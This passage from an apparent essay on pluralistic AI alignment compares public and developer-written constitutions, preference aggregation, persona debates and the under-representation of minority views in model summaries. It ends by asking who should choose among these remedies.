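If the ten people who want gentle replies form their own group, "be blunt" and "be gentle" both score zero. The constitution then contains no rule about tone, so tone is left to the judge model. If the ten are spread evenly across two groups, "be blunt" scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and becomes a rule. With only two groups for the whole United States, many minorities will be split across groups like this. More groups would help find them but would also make the test stricter. With five, 90% agreement in each gives a score of only 0.59.

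Huang and colleagues used constitutional AI to train two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's constitution put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
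| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0 | 22 |

The Elo scores, which come from people's choices between models, show no significant difference in helpfulness. The 22-point gap in harmlessness is barely significant and corresponds to a win rate of only about 53%. It's also unclear which model the gap favors, because the paper calls the measure harmlessness in its text but harmfulness in its table. The clearest benefit was lower bias on all nine social dimensions of a separate test.

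The public model was also 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans' political opinions, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. A public process can therefore produce a model that expresses fewer of the public's views.

Participants voted on statements one at a time, so nobody approved the constitution as a whole, and the researchers left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. In Moral Graph Elicitation, participants instead judge which of two values is wiser, but their votes still decide the answer.

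*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) selects a demographically representative panel from PRISM's raters. When the researchers tested models against the 75 clauses of the public constitution, those trained on the panel's choices ranked above those trained on everyone's. Selecting a panel this way helps if the original raters were unrepresentative, but a minority of 10% can still lose every vote on a perfectly representative panel.

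### Debates between simulated people

*Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues, 2026) tries to find a wider range of reasons without asking more people. A language model plays several personas that debate each preference pair and offer competing explanations. The explanations become principles, and a judge model or a decision tree applies them. On two preference datasets about creative work, the method predicted choices better on average than simpler ways of extracting principles, and language models preferred its constitutions.

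A debate between personas seems useful for creative writing, where one reader may like a story for its plot and another for its prose. But it can't show how many people hold each view, or whether anyone does. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found that when a model answered in character, its answers on many issues varied much less than real people's opinions. The model tended to repeat the most common view of whatever group it was playing, so minority views within the group disappeared.

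Models may also fail to keep up a disagreement. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), personas debated and drafted constitutions, and two of the six model families couldn't sustain the adversarial role. The debate changed what the final document emphasized but not how novel it was. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) describes a more careful set-up, in which the five agents in each group have different personas that together cover the full spread of viewpoints. Finding out what that spread is still requires asking people.

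### Minority views in summaries

Even when people speak for themselves, a language model may leave some people out when it summarises what they wrote. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a test of this in which researchers collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions and had language models summarise them. Another 4,500 people wrote their own opinions and rated how well the summaries represented them. The researchers trained a small model on these ratings and used it to score summaries by 18 language models on a scale from 0 to 1.

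To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions each on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives, and asked participants whether their view differed from most Americans'. The summaries were less representative of participants who said yes, by up to 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. When software instead picked out opinions with unusual content, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed gaps of only 0.001 to 0.002. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by about 0.07 in overall quality.

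The effect seems real, but its size is uncertain because the scores come from a model whose correlation with human ratings was only about 0.48. Some self-described minority opinions were also vague, such as one that more data was needed to judge tariffs, and vague opinions are harder to represent. The two ways of finding minorities had less than 10% overlap in the people they identified, so a builder who checks for only one kind of minority could miss the other.

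*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites several earlier studies for the claim that models' summaries often under-represent minority views. Sometimes the prompt contributes to this. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) trains a model to write a consensus view, using a prompt that tells it to count opinions and take the majority's side. The model must include arguments from everyone, but if opinions split 51 to 49 in favour, it must still write a "consensus" in favour.

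*REFER* (2025) has language models estimate how common each opinion is, compare a summary with those frequencies, and correct the summary. This could help with a long report, but a hierarchy with five headings has little room. If headings were assigned in proportion to support, a value held by 10% of people would get half a heading.

Auto-Rubric ends by grouping criteria under headings, which is a summary of this kind. A builder could test it by asking raters whether the finished checks cover their reasons, then comparing the answers of raters in the minority with those of a random sample of the others.

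### Individual weights and separate hierarchies

Another remedy is to keep one set of headings but let each person weight them differently. Suppose that a blunt reply scores 0.9 for candour and 0.3 for kindness, while a gentle one scores 0.6 and 0.8:

| Weights (candour, kindness) | Blunt reply | Gentle reply |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (0.8, 0.2) | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Minority (0.4, 0.6) | 0.54 | 0.72 |
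| Average of all 100 people (0.76, 0.24) | 0.76 | 0.65 |

Averaging the weights gives everyone blunt replies, while individual weights give each person the kind of reply they prefer. But learning individual weights takes effort from users, and storing them creates a privacy risk. The individual preference profiles in *From Weights to Words*, for example, needed 20 choices from each person. Shared headings also don't help when people disagree about what a heading means, as the two uHelp communities did about fairness.

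A developer who doesn't know which user is which could try to reflect the population's preferences in proportion. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that can trade this goal off against choosing the option that beats every other head-to-head. Giving blunt replies 90% of the time and gentle ones 10% of the time would work poorly here. The ten people who want gentle replies would get them only a tenth of the time, and the share of users who get the wrong kind of reply would rise to 18%, from 10% if every reply were blunt.

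Separate hierarchies can handle deeper differences. *Inverse Constitutional AI* suggests using its constitutions to adapt models to individuals or groups. If a builder extracts principles from the ten people's choices alone, "prefer the gentler reply" has a precision of 100%. But the builder then needs enough feedback from each group and has to audit each hierarchy separately.

Someone also has to define the groups, and some members of each group will disagree with its majority. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported continued privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and indigenous groups) and 48% supported equal treatment. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, so a separate hierarchy for Malays could still conflict with the views of up to 27% of them.

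### Who should choose the remedy

Developers and researchers usually decide whose feedback counts. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) reviewed 95 papers in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*. Of the 50 that used human feedback to steer large language models, almost all relied on crowdworkers, and at least 13 had their own authors do tasks such as writing prompts or defining a constitution. Kirk and colleagues call for a more open and democratic process, with outside scrutiny, to decide how different people's views shape models.

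The best argument for one public standard is that a model's answers can affect people who aren't in the conversation. A user who wants help deceiving a relative shouldn't be able to set the weight on honesty to zero. A single standard is also easier for the public to read, debate and enforce than thousands of private profiles.

The case for having more than one standard is strongest when the answer mainly affects the person who asked. The 90 people who like blunt replies gain nothing if the other ten have to read them too. A single standard also has little authority when the public is almost evenly split, as young Malaysians were.

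A reasonable approach is to let whoever bears the consequences decide. A user could choose the tone of medical advice, a community like those on uHelp could define fairness for its own app, and a public process could set the rules that protect everyone else. Whatever tone the user chooses, the advice should keep the warning about suddenly stopping a prescribed drug, because she needs it to make an informed choice.

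This approach doesn't settle every case, because people can disagree about who is affected. The participant in the moral graph trial who called abortion murder thought the girl's decision concerned another person's life, which many people would deny. A developer has a commercial interest in avoiding controversy, so it shouldn't settle such questions alone. A representative panel could decide which questions need a common rule, and the developer could publish how each group voted, so that people who are overruled can see this and object.
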